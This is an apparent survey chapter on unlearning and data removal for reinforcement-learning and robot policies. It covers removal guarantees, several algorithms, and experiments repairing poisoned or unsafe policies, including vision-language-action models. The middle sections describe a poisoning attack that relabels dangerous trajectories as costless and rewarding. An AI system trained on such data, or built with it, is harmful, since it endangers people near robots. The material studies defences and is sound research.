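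Average performance can hide such damage. Suppose an agent has a return of −44 in each of 19 retained mazes, and an edit lowers the return in one of them to −273.5, as it did in the forgotten maze. The average falls only to −56. Ye and colleagues also tested their edited agents in five new mazes and found little loss in average performance, but this doesn't rule out a serious loss in a maze that closely resembles the forgotten one. Developers should separately test the retained environments most similar to the forgotten one, and report the worst result as well as the average.

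Gong and colleagues checked whether their edit to forget trajectories had also erased retained ones. The audit classified 77% to 82% of the retained trajectories as training data in edited agents, close to the 75% to 81% in retrained agents. Without the convergence phase, the shares for edited agents fell by 4 to 10 percentage points on average. The convergence phase therefore protects what the agent learned from retained data as well as its returns. These figures are again averages, so they don't show what happened to the retained trajectories most similar to the forgotten ones.

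Similar data can also make successful removal look like failure. *Data Duplication* points out that even retraining can fail a check if a copy of the deleted data remains in the training set. This could easily happen with a driving log that contains many drives along the same road. Comparing the unlearned policy with retrained ones would avoid the false alarm, because the retrained policies would have learned from the same remaining drives.

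*UBA-ORL* showed in 2026 that people can misuse deletion requests to damage a policy, so developers need to repeat their tests after every deletion.

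## What can removal guarantee?

Li and colleagues trained 19 policies for the cup-placing arm without the bad demonstrations and compared them with edited policies. Each of these edited policies was more unusual than any of the 19, so they rejected the claim that editing had matched retraining. The same test could not have confirmed that claim with any number of retrained policies, so a guarantee has to come from a proof about the removal procedure.

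### Exact and approximate removal

Because training involves chance, retraining without the forget set $D_f$ can produce many different policies, some more probable than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same policies with the same probabilities:

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D),\,D_f)\ \overset{d}{=}\ \text{Train}(D\setminus D_f)$$

Here $D$ is the full dataset and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same probability distribution as". *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition and notes that nobody can check it by inspecting a single model, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters and the same dataset can lead to different ones. The evidence for exact removal is that the developer used a procedure with this property, so the data owner has to trust that the developer ran it correctly.

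Approximate unlearning with a proved bound allows a small difference, set by two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Take any event, such as "the car goes straight at the first junction". If $p$ is its probability after unlearning and $q$ its probability under the reference procedure, then

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} q + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$$

Suppose $q$ is 10% and $\delta$ is negligible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p$ must lie between 9% and 11%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can be from 3.7% to 27%. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

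Some definitions compare the edited model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, rather than with one that has only been retrained. A procedure that replaced every policy with random weights would satisfy such a definition perfectly, so a guarantee about performance needs a separate proof.

Differential privacy uses the same inequalities but compares training on a dataset with training on the same dataset after one record is changed. The guarantee must hold for every record before anyone has asked for a deletion. It therefore limits each record's influence but does not remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a limit of zero would make learning impossible.

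A differentially private policy already satisfies approximate unlearning for any single record, but the guarantee weakens for groups of records. If training has $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one record, the bound for 100 records is $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. Unlearning can be less restrictive because it has to hide only the forget set's influence.

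### Retraining one shard at a time

The simplest exact method that saves computation is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues named after its parts: sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. Split the data into $K$ shards, and each shard into $R$ slices.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add one slice at a time, and save the model before each addition.
3. Combine the models' answers by majority vote.
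4. To delete a record, go back to the version saved before its slice, and repeat the rest of that model's training without the record.

The other models never trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. With $K$ shards of $R$ slices each, the method can handle one deletion up to $K(R+1)/2$ times as fast as full retraining, or 510 times as fast with 20 shards of 50 slices.

The measured speedups were much smaller because several deletion requests usually affect more than one shard. Eight randomly placed records fall into about seven of 20 shards on average. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, which was 4.63 times as fast as retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy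 fell by 19 points because each model had too little data. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

SISA fits offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning because the recordings are fixed. A developer could keep each drive within one shard, so that deleting it would leave the other shards unchanged. Voting could be dangerous in a car, though. If only one drive contains a certain hazard, only one of the 20 models learns about it, and the other 19 can outvote it. Steering angles are also hard to combine. If half the models pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging their angles could steer the car straight into it.

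In online learning, the shards do not stay isolated if the agent acts on the models' combined vote, because each model then affects the data that all the others receive. Deleting a record from one shard leaves its indirect effects in the rest. Each model could instead collect its own data, but then 20 agents would have to explore separately, and the affected one would have to explore again after a deletion.

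### Keeping a training run that could have happened anyway

Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid most of this repetition by making each user's data matter very little. In their setting, every training episode belongs to a different user, and one user later asks for their data to be deleted.

Total variation distance measures a user's effect as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The learning algorithm is $\rho$-stable, which means replacing one user changes the probability of any training outcome by at most $\rho$.

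Stability saves work because the developer can usually keep the finished policy. Suppose training with a certain user's data has a 52% chance of producing a policy that turns left and a 48% chance of producing one that turns right. Without that data, each chance is 50%, so the distance is 0.02. If the finished policy turns right, the developer keeps it. If it turns left, the developer keeps it with probability 50/52, about 96%, and otherwise switches to the policy that turns right. The chance of ending with the left-turning policy is then 52% × 50/52 = 50%, the same as training without the user's data, although the developer changes the policy only 2% of the time. This kind of rule is called a maximal coupling.

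Nguyen-Tang and Arora make a real learner stable by adding random noise to its running totals. These totals record how often the learner took each action in each state, how often each state followed, and how much reward it received. The learner computes every new policy from the noisy totals.

A tree limits how much noise builds up in the total. It groups the episodes into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and stores one noise value for each block. The total after seven episodes combines the noisy totals for episodes 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three noise values instead of seven. After a million episodes, the total contains at most about 20 noise values.

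To delete the user from episode 5, the procedure works as follows:

1. Replace the user's contribution with that of a dummy user.
2. Recalculate the exact total of every block that contains episode 5, starting with the smallest.
3. For each block, compare how probable the old noisy total is under the new exact total and under the old one. Keep it with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above 1.
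4. If every block passes, keep the whole run. If a block fails, replace its noisy total and rerun the episodes that come after the block.

For example, the deletion might lower an exact count from 40 to 39 when the noisy count is 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The ratio is 0.992, so the procedure keeps the old noisy count with a probability of 99.2%. Otherwise, it replaces that count with its mirror image, 39 + 40 − 60 = 19.

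If all the noisy totals stay the same, so do all the later policies. The later users would then have interacted with the same policies and responded the same way, so there is no need to run their episodes again.

### The cost of stability

With $T$ episodes, a removal costs on average a fraction $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ of retraining. A smaller $\rho$ slows learning because it needs more noise.

They measure the slowdown by regret, the total reward the learner loses over all $T$ episodes compared with using the best policy throughout. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the regret is, with high probability, at most

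$$H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^3S^2A + \frac{H^{2.5}S^2A}{\rho}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, the second is a fixed start-up cost, and the third comes from the noise. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed $HT$.

The table applies these formulas to a small problem with 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and $\rho = 0.01$.

| | 1 million episodes | 1 billion episodes |
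|---|---|---|
| Removal, as a share of retraining | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary learning term | 0.9 million | 28 million |
| Start-up term | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Stability term | 51 million | 51 million |
| Largest possible regret | 10 million | 10 billion |

With a million episodes, removal takes little computation, but the regret bound is useless because even a learner that never earned any reward would satisfy it. With a billion episodes, the bound's three terms add up to about 81 million, which is less than 1% of the largest possible regret.

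The missing constants make the result less favourable. The full theorem bounds the chance of having to rerun episodes at 6.3% for a million episodes. With the constants and logarithms from the proof included, the regret bound at 95% confidence is about 900 times the largest possible regret at a billion episodes. It falls below the largest possible regret only after more than two trillion episodes.

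Bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, but the algorithm's own settings would also slow learning with a million episodes. The algorithm ignores its estimate for an action in a state until the noisy visit count passes a threshold. For a million episodes, the threshold is about 410,000 visits, but the 80 state-action pairs average only 12,500 visits each at each step of the episode, so the algorithm would never use most of its estimates. For a billion episodes, the threshold is about 830,000 and the average is 12.5 million, so the algorithm could learn.

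Nguyen-Tang and Arora also prove that every $\rho$-stable algorithm must, in some environments, have a regret of at least the order of

$$H\sqrt{SAT} + \frac{SAH}{\rho}$$

In the example, the second term is 80,000, compared with 51 million in the upper bound. The paper describes its algorithm as nearly optimal because the gap does not grow with the number of episodes, but a factor of more than 600 leaves room for a much better algorithm.

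A developer could also choose a larger $\rho$, such as $\sqrt{HS^3A/T}$, which makes the stability term equal to the ordinary learning term. For a million episodes, $\rho$ is 0.57 and the formula puts the work of removal above 100% of retraining, so there is no saving. For a billion episodes, $\rho$ is 0.018 and removal takes about 8% as much work as retraining.

Storing the full tree for a million episodes also takes enough memory for about 70 billion numbers. The method works only with tables, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave neural networks as an open problem. They report no experiments.

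### A dummy user and the users who came later

The dummy keeps the number of episodes the same, so the blocks in the tree keep their shape. The developer may choose any dummy, such as one whose episode represents a neutral interaction. Exact removal here means that the run could have come from training with the dummy in the deleted user's place. One dummy among a million users hardly matters. But if a tenth of the users left, a tenth of the episodes would contain invented data, and the regret bound would no longer apply, because it requires all episodes to come from the same environment.

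The proof also makes two strong assumptions about the other users. It treats each one as a list of responses to every sequence of actions the agent might take, and it assumes that the same users would have arrived in the same order whatever the earlier policies did. A recommender that drove some customers away would break the second assumption.

The list of responses matters only when a block fails its test. The procedure then reruns later episodes, possibly with different policies, and requires the responses that those users would have given. A simulator can generate these responses, but a log of real users cannot supply them. The operator would have to bring the users back or predict their behaviour, and a wrong prediction would make the removal inexact. Guaranteeing recollection, in which the changed agent collects new data for the later episodes, requires these responses.

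### Deleting rewards from a bandit's log

When the log is fixed, nobody has to respond again. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that ran the maze experiments) proves guarantees for the simplest offline case, where a learner must pick one arm using a log of arms and rewards. The learner scores each arm by its average recorded reward minus a penalty, which is larger for arms with fewer records, and picks the one with the highest score.

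One way to delete $k$ records from one arm is rollback, which subtracts the deleted rewards from the stored total and recalculates the score. This gives the same result as retraining and takes almost no computation. Another is to leave the score as it is and add enough random noise to satisfy the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition. Adding noise can lead to a better choice of arm than rollback when few records would remain, because the noisy score still uses the deleted rewards. A person who wants their data to have no influence might object to that.

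Their algorithm adds noise only if the deleted records come from the arm the learner had picked and the required guarantee is weak enough. Otherwise, it uses exact removal. In one of their test settings, 3,000 records are spread evenly over five arms, and 80 are deleted from one of them. With $\delta = 0.00001$, under their theoretical rule, the algorithm would add noise only for $\varepsilon$ above about 15. That allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than three million, so exact removal is the better choice for any meaningful guarantee in that setting.

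The proofs show that when $\varepsilon$ is small, noise cannot offer much improvement over learning from the records that remain. Suppose $n$ of the arm's records remain, the log has $N$ records and $m$ arms, and the best arm has at least $n$ records. After rollback, the expected loss from picking the wrong arm is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(Nm)/n}$. In the worst case, no method can get below the order of $e^{-\varepsilon}\sqrt{1/n}$. For small $\varepsilon$, these bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor.

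These performance results assume that the choice of records to delete did not depend on their rewards. Suppose an arm succeeded in five of ten recorded tries, and someone deletes three of the failures. Its average rises from 50% to 71%, although the arm is no better than before. Rollback still removes the three records exactly, but the learner may now pick a bad arm. Safety repairs would often violate this assumption, because removing harmful experience often means choosing records by their outcomes. Ye, Wang and colleagues leave broader offline reinforcement learning, where actions also lead to new states, for future work.

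### Adding noise to a neural network

For neural networks, most earlier proofs of approximate unlearning required a bowl-shaped loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that such methods scale poorly to deep networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, remove this requirement by adding noise while they fine-tune the model on the retain set. They first scale down the parameters $\theta$, if necessary, so that the vector's length is at most $C_0$. Each step is then

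$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, "clip" limits its length to $C_1$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ shrinks the parameters and $\xi_t$ is random noise.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a model retrained without the forget set. The first scaling puts the two starting points at most $2C_0$ apart, and clipping limits how much each step can increase that distance. With enough noise, the two runs become almost indistinguishable. The developer can then fine-tune on the retain set as usual, which cannot bring the deleted information back.

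The method was tested on image classifiers after 10% of the training data was deleted, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. A network with 20,000 parameters reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% accuracy in 23 passes, compared with 30. In a harder task that built on a network already trained on public photos, the method saved only two passes out of 34. A differentially private version of that classifier never got above 20% accuracy, even with the much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$.

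The noise severely damages the network during unlearning. In one test of the 20,000-parameter network, each step added noise with a total length of about 35 to parameters whose length had been limited to 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero before ordinary fine-tuning restored it. The settings also halved the parameters at every step, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of their original values remained. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to useful information that survived in the network, but it is unclear how much could have survived this much noise and shrinkage.

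Larger networks lose more accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

They also explain why the guarantee and the saving conflict. The proof covers any starting point, including a network with random weights. Suppose 100 steps of noisy fine-tuning reliably turned the original model into a good one. With $\varepsilon = 1$, if fine-tuning fails 10% of the time from the original model, it fails at most about 27% of the time from random weights. The same 100 steps would then usually train a good model from scratch, so retraining would be just as fast. A method whose proof covers any starting point therefore cannot have both good performance and a large saving.

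The paper's own version adds noise to one part of the network at a time and replaces the worst-case distance between the two starting points with an estimate of the real distance between the original and retrained models. These changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy in image tests, but the guarantee now depends on the estimate being right.

No published study appears to have applied noisy fine-tuning to a reinforcement learning policy. Imitation learning would be the easiest place to start, because the method needs only gradients on the retained demonstrations and makes no assumptions about the loss. Model size would be an obstacle. With the same noise per parameter, the noise vector for π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, would be about 400 times as long as the one for the 20,000-parameter classifier.

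In offline reinforcement learning, adding noise only to the policy would not be enough to guarantee removal if the original value network, which also trained on the forget set, continued to guide the fine-tuning. In online learning, a proof for noisy fine-tuning on the recorded data would cover retraining on that data, but not retraining in which the policy collects new data.

### Choosing the data and judging the policy

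All these proofs assume that the forget set has already been chosen. If an attribution method blames the wrong drives for a car's near-collisions, exact unlearning will remove those drives, but the cause will remain. Bourtoule and colleagues exclude the repair of poisoned models from their work because it must restore accuracy but doesn't need such a strict definition of removal.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's guarantee holds for a deletion that does not depend on how training turned out, but a developer repairing a policy asks for a deletion because the policy behaves badly. In the example with the two turns, suppose turning left is dangerous and the developer deletes the user's data only after seeing a policy that turns left. The procedure keeps that policy 96% of the time, whereas retraining from scratch would produce it only 50% of the time, so retraining would be the better choice for a safety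 repair.

Stability also limits what removing one user's data can achieve. If $\rho$ is 0.01 and training produces a dangerous policy half the time, leaving out any one user's data would still produce one at least 49% of the time. The same limit protects the policy from a single malicious user, but it doesn't restrict what 100 of them could do together. Removing one user takes 3.7% as much computation as retraining, so removing 27 users one by one would take about as much as retraining once.

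Even when the developer names the right data, removal guarantees only that the new policy matches the reference policy. The reference policy may still be dangerous, as with the accident in episode 435. Li and colleagues note that removing a harmful habit may also make the robot succeed less often.

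## Does removal make unsafe robot policies safe?

Researchers can find out whether an edited policy is safe only by running it. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) tested edited policies on simulated robots whose training data the researchers had poisoned. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous behavior from large models that control robot arms, in a few cases on real robots.

### Poisoning a policy that has a cost limit

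Jiang and colleagues use a form of offline reinforcement learning in which each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward. A robot might incur a cost for entering a hazard. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return whose expected cost over an episode stays within a limit $\kappa$, here 10. The learner usually has one value network that predicts future reward ($Q_r$) and another that predicts future cost ($Q_c$).

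To create the poison, they trained a hostile policy with one of three aims: to collect as much cost as possible ("Max Cost"), as much reward as possible regardless of cost ("Max Reward"), or as little reward as possible ("Min Reward"). They recorded its most extreme trajectories and set all their costs to zero. For Max Cost and Max Reward, they also replaced the rewards with high ones, so dangerous behaviour looked both rewarding and harmless. The poison made up 5% or 15% of the training data.

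The experiments covered 96 settings, one for each combination of the three attacks, two poisoning levels, four learning algorithms and four tasks. The tasks were reaching a goal among hazards (PointGoal), driving in circles within boundaries (CarCircle), walking below a speed limit (AntVelocity) and pushing a box (PointPush). The poisoned policy exceeded the cost limit in 77 of the 96 settings.

### How Safe-RULE edits the policy

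Safe-RULE runs for 5,000 steps, compared with a million in the original training. On clean data, the value networks continue their normal training. On poisoned steps, they minimise

$$\text{softplus}\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar Q_r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{softplus}\big(\kappa+\sigma-Q_c(s,a)\big)$$

where $\text{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$ is close to zero for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large $x$. The first loss lowers the predicted reward of a poisoned action towards $\bar Q_r$, a modest value taken from the clean data. The second raises its predicted cost above the limit by a margin $\sigma$ of 0.5. A poisoned action with a predicted cost of 2 incurs a loss of 8.5. At a predicted cost of 10.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 15 it is only 0.01, so the push fades once the network rates the action as unsafe.

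The policy has its own pair of objectives. In states from the clean data, it learns to choose rewarding actions with a predicted cost within the limit. In states from the poisoned data, it minimises

$$\mathbb{1}[Q_c\ge\kappa]\,Q_r(s,\pi(s)) + \text{softplus}\big(\kappa+\sigma-Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big)$$

The first term applies only to actions already rated unsafe and favours those with a low predicted reward. The second term shrinks as the predicted cost of the policy's chosen action rises.

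An adjustable weight between 0.01 and 1 balances forgetting against the clean objective. Each update changes the weight by a quarter of 10.5 minus the average predicted cost in the poisoned states. If that average is 4, one update adds about 1.6, which takes the weight to its maximum. The weight falls only when the average exceeds 10.5. For one algorithm on AntVelocity, reward fell by 23 with this schedule and by 739 with the weight fixed at 1.

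### Results against the limit

The table shows some of the largest improvements and some of the worst remaining costs.

| Algorithm and task | Attack | Cost before | Cost after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag, PointGoal | Max Cost, 15% | 262.1 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| BEAR-Lag, AntVelocity | Max Cost, 15% | 520.3 | 2.3 | 2,738 | 2,535 |
| CPQ, CarCircle | Max Cost, 15% | 195.9 | 0.7 | 174 | 345 |
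| BCQ-Lag, CarCircle | Max Cost, 15% | 136.2 | 34.4 | 331 | 365 |
| BCQ-Lag, AntVelocity | Min Reward, 5% | 123.9 | 36.2 | 2,782 | 2,571 |
| COptiDICE, CarCircle | Max Cost, 5% | 94.1 | 38.3 | 191 | 175 |

Safe-RULE brought 46 of the 77 unsafe policies within the limit. Reward fell in 35 settings. In 47 of the 96 settings, the policy stayed above the limit, lost reward, or both.

A policy that ignores the cost limit can earn more reward by taking risks, so a drop in reward is not always a fault, but exceeding the limit is harder to justify. Twelve policies ended with more than twice the permitted cost, even though most of them had improved considerably.

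Many other results are too close to the limit to classify with confidence. Ten policies finished less than one point above it, and ten finished no more than one point below. The tables include no margins of error, and they sometimes list different values for the same setting. For example, the cost after removal for BCQ-Lag on CarCircle with 5% Max Cost poison is 10.2 in one table and 7.6 in another.

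### Comparison with other repairs

Jiang and colleagues also tested TrajDeleter, Gong and colleagues' method for making actions from unwanted trajectories less likely. They ran the original version, which accounts for only reward, and their own extension, which also accounts for cost. The next table shows how many of the 24 policies for each learning algorithm were above the limit.

| Algorithm | Poisoned | Safe-RULE | TrajDeleter | TrajDeleter with cost |
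|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 23 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| CPQ | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| BEAR-Lag | 20 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Total of 96 | 77 | 31 | 38 | 27 |

Safe-RULE left fewer policies above the limit than the original TrajDeleter, but more than the cost-aware version. Its reward was higher than the cost-aware version's in 66 settings, lower in 26 and equal in four. Some of TrajDeleter's policies kept their costs low but earned very little reward. With COptiDICE, however, the cost-aware TrajDeleter usually had higher reward too. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that Safe-RULE performs better therefore holds for reward but not for the number of policies within the limit. In seven settings, the tables show exactly the same cost and reward for Safe-RULE and the original TrajDeleter, so some of these entries may not come from separate runs.

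The Safe-RULE paper compares its method with fine-tuning on clean data only in charts. It reports that Safe-RULE did better than fine-tuning under the Max Cost attack and slightly worse than retraining on clean data. With CPQ, Safe-RULE took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 7.0, and retraining took 132 to 276. The retrained policies were trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as the poisoned ones. If the timings refer to the longer runs, retraining for the original million steps would take 13 to 28 minutes, and Safe-RULE would be only two to four times as fast.

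Gong and colleagues had more success in their poisoning experiment, which measured return and had no cost limit. They replaced the actions in 1% or 5% of the data with 1.5 times their mean value, trained simulated robots on the poisoned data, and then used TrajDeleter to remove the altered trajectories.

| Robot | Retrained on clean data | Poisoned, 1% | After removal | Poisoned, 5% | After removal |
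|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,357 | 2,169 | 3,299 | 2,059 | 3,421 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,761 | 5,263 | 6,029 | 5,455 | 5,679 |
| Walker2D | 3,868 | 3,127 | 3,949 | 3,158 | 3,855 |

Removal restored the average return to within 5% of retraining in every case. This attack was cruder than those in *Safe-RULE*, because it distorted actions without disguising dangerous behaviour as safe. A high return also does not establish safety. In the earlier table, the poisoned BCQ-Lag policy on AntVelocity earned a higher return than the repaired one but had over three times the cost.

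### Finding the poison first

Both experiments gave the removal method a complete and correct list of the poisoned trajectories. Jiang and colleagues call this assumption standard and leave finding those trajectories to a separate detection step. Their attack makes detection difficult because the false labels make the poisoned trajectories look like some of the best data in the log, so a filter that discarded high-cost or low-reward trajectories would keep them.

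An incomplete list of poisoned trajectories could leave much of the damage in place. If 5% of a dataset were poisoned and a detector found four fifths of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data would still be poisoned. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, poisoning 1% of the data lowered the hopping robot's return by 35%, almost as much as the 39% drop from poisoning 5%. Safe-RULE would also treat the missed trajectories as clean and continue learning from their false labels.

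Wrongly flagging a good trajectory could be worse, because Safe-RULE would place it in the forget set and push the policy towards actions rated unsafe in the trajectory's ordinary states.

### What the robot does in the forgotten states

That push is by design. Jiang and colleagues write that the policy's forgetting loss encourages actions "considered unsafe on the forget states" so that the policy moves away from the poisoned data.

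Suppose a poisoned log for the junction car includes a drive straight off the road that is labelled as having zero cost. Safe-RULE first makes a useful correction to the cost network, which might then predict a cost of 11 for going straight and 3 for braking. But the cost term in the policy's loss is 0.47 for going straight and 7.5 for braking, so the term favours going straight in that state, as the attacker wanted.

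In practice the clean data counteract this push. Poisoned and clean trajectories come from the same environment and probably share many states, especially near the start, where the clean objective favours safe actions. The low costs in many test episodes suggest that this objective usually outweighs the push in states the robot normally visits. It has less influence in states that only the hostile policy reached, such as the middle of a hazard. A robot could end up there after a skid, a collision or a sensor error. The reported costs come from ordinary test episodes, none of which started in such states.

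The theoretical guarantee doesn't show that removal makes a policy safe either. Jiang and colleagues prove that the share of poisoned steps still rated safe is at most the cost network's average forgetting loss divided by $\sigma$. If every poisoned step reached the target of 10.5 exactly, this limit would be 139%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. Predicted costs would have to reach about 13.5 to lower the limit to 10%. The guarantee also covers only the network's predictions, and the robot may still take a poisoned action after its predicted cost rises.

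A developer who knows the true costs can more simply correct the labels on the poisoned trajectories instead of removing them. These trajectories record real actions with false costs, so restoring the correct costs would turn them into examples of what to avoid. A policy trained on the corrected log would learn more about the hazards than one trained without those trajectories.

### Editing a vision-language-action model in stages

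A vision-language-action model might reach towards a person's hand because it misrecognises an object, links the instruction to the wrong part of the image, or has learned to reach in that direction. *VLA-Forget* therefore edits the vision layers first, then the projector between vision and language, and finally the upper language layers that generate actions.

Within the language model, the method chooses layers by comparing how strongly the two datasets pull on them:

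$$\text{Sig}(l)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\rVert}$$

A layer whose gradient has length 6 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set scores 3, so changing it should weaken the unwanted behaviour with relatively little effect on other behaviour. The edit then increases the model's error on the forget set and moves its outputs there away from the originals, while other losses preserve its actions and visual representations elsewhere. When the forgetting and retaining gradients oppose each other, the method removes the conflicting part.

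The table shows the results for OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, on recorded robot data from Open X-Embodiment.

| Method | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget, vision layers only | 65% | 12% |
| VLA-Forget, projector only | 75% | 15% |
| VLA-Forget, language layers only | 74% | 8% |
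| VLA-Forget, projector and language layers | 77% | 6% |
| VLA-Forget, all three | 78% | 5% |

VLA-Forget matched gradient ascent's low violation rate while preserving nearly twice as much task success. Editing the vision layers added little once the other two parts of the model had changed.

Actual safety is hard to judge from these numbers. The tables omit both the unedited model and one retrained without the forget set, so readers cannot tell how many violations the edit prevented. Recordings also do not change in response to a robot's movements, and it is unclear how the study measured task success on them. *VLA-Forget* lists tests on real robots as future work.

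### Suppressing the features behind a failure

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* deals with a specific failure, in which a robot closes its gripper on empty air and then carries on as though it were holding the object. The method, SOUL, starts with recorded runs of the policy and looks for internal signals that accompany this failure:

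1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity down into 4,096 features, of which at most 100 are active at a time.
2. Measure how strongly each feature responds to different parts of the image, such as the gripper, in successful runs, hallucinated failures and other failures.
3. Choose the five features most closely tied to hallucinated failures and the five most closely tied to success.
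4. Train the policy to weaken the first five and strengthen the other five.

The main score in the third step is a feature's average peak in hallucinated failures minus the mean of its average peaks in the other two groups. If these averages are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.55. Including the other failures helps avoid features that merely indicate that something went wrong.

In simulation, OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of runs before the edit and 44% after it, while its success rate rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, a later version of π0, hallucinations fell from 40% to 23% and success rose from 42% to 54%. Gradient ascent on the failed runs made both models hallucinate more, and their success rates fell to 0% and 5%.

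The researchers also tested SOUL on a real Franka arm, with 50 runs spread across the two models. The rate of success without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points on average, or about ten runs at most. Across their tests, 89% of previously correct behaviour remained correct after the edit, so some skills were lost even though the averages rose.

SOUL's "forget set" consists of internal features instead of training data, so the result says nothing about which demonstrations caused the failure.

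### Taking over halfway through a task

A test that starts at the beginning of a task can miss what an edited policy does later. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the RL-IF group), the original policy began a prohibited task and an edited policy then took over. Some edited policies did not turn on a stove when they started the task from the beginning, but turned it on in every run when they took over halfway.

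Stopping could also be dangerous. Some edited policies left a bottle-placing task unfinished by dropping the bottle, which would count as successful removal in a test of task completion. The table shows the averages after a takeover in three sets of simulated tasks. An incident is a defined physical event, such as dropping an object.

| Policy | Completed prohibited task | Physical incident |
|---|---|---|
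| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| VLA-Forget, adapted to this model | 30.9% | 20.3% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The adapted version of VLA-Forget prevented most completions but caused more incidents than the original policy. Gradient ascent pushed the robot's commands to its controller's limits in every run.

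The most successful policy used SAFI, the method that Liu and colleagues propose. SAFI keeps the demonstrations of the prohibited task but replaces their actions with commands to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. Training on these examples at every stage of the task teaches the robot to stop, and a policy trained without them completed the prohibited task in nearly every run. SAFI also trains on ordinary demonstrations to preserve the robot's other skills, which it lost when they were left out.

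Forgetting an unsafe behavior does not give a robot a safe one to use instead, so a developer has to supply it. Holding still is not always suitable. A car in the middle of a junction, for example, would need a different response. Liu and colleagues use SAFI only for tasks in which a scripted hold passes a safety check.

### Repairing a real robot arm

Li and colleagues' cup experiment tests removal more directly, because they knew which 30 demonstrations had taught the robot to knock the cup over. They compared several repairs on a small policy trained from scratch and on π0.5, which they had adapted to the task. The table shows successes in 20 trials on the real arm.

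| Policy | Small policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent on the bad demonstrations | 7 | 8 |
| Brief fine-tuning on the good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Correction at the moments that went wrong | 18 | 17 |
| Retrained on the good demonstrations | 20 | 19 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as the targeted correction for π0.5, so a developer should try it before using a more complex method. But fine-tuning repaired little in the small policy.

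The correction also changed how the robot failed. The original π0.5 policy failed 18 times, 17 of them by swaying and knocking the cup over. After the correction, neither policy did this, and the few remaining failures were mostly early drops or timeouts.

Twenty trials are too few to show that the danger is gone. The original π0.5 policy succeeded at only two of the cup's 20 starting positions, so a test of only those two would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also tested the policies one after another, so changes in the equipment over time could explain part of the differences in their results.

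### Can a suppressed behaviour come back?

Suppressing a behaviour and removing the data behind it can produce the same actions in a test while leaving different things in the network.

The targeted correction of the cup-placing policy covered only 8.6% of the bad demonstrations' frames. Li and colleagues found that in those frames, the corrected policy's error was 1.07 times that of a retrained policy. In the final part of the demonstrations, which was not corrected, its error was only 0.20 times the retrained policy's, so the policy had retained that part in detail. The researchers also warn that the repair holds only in situations similar to the training data, so an arm already far along the wrong path may still follow it.

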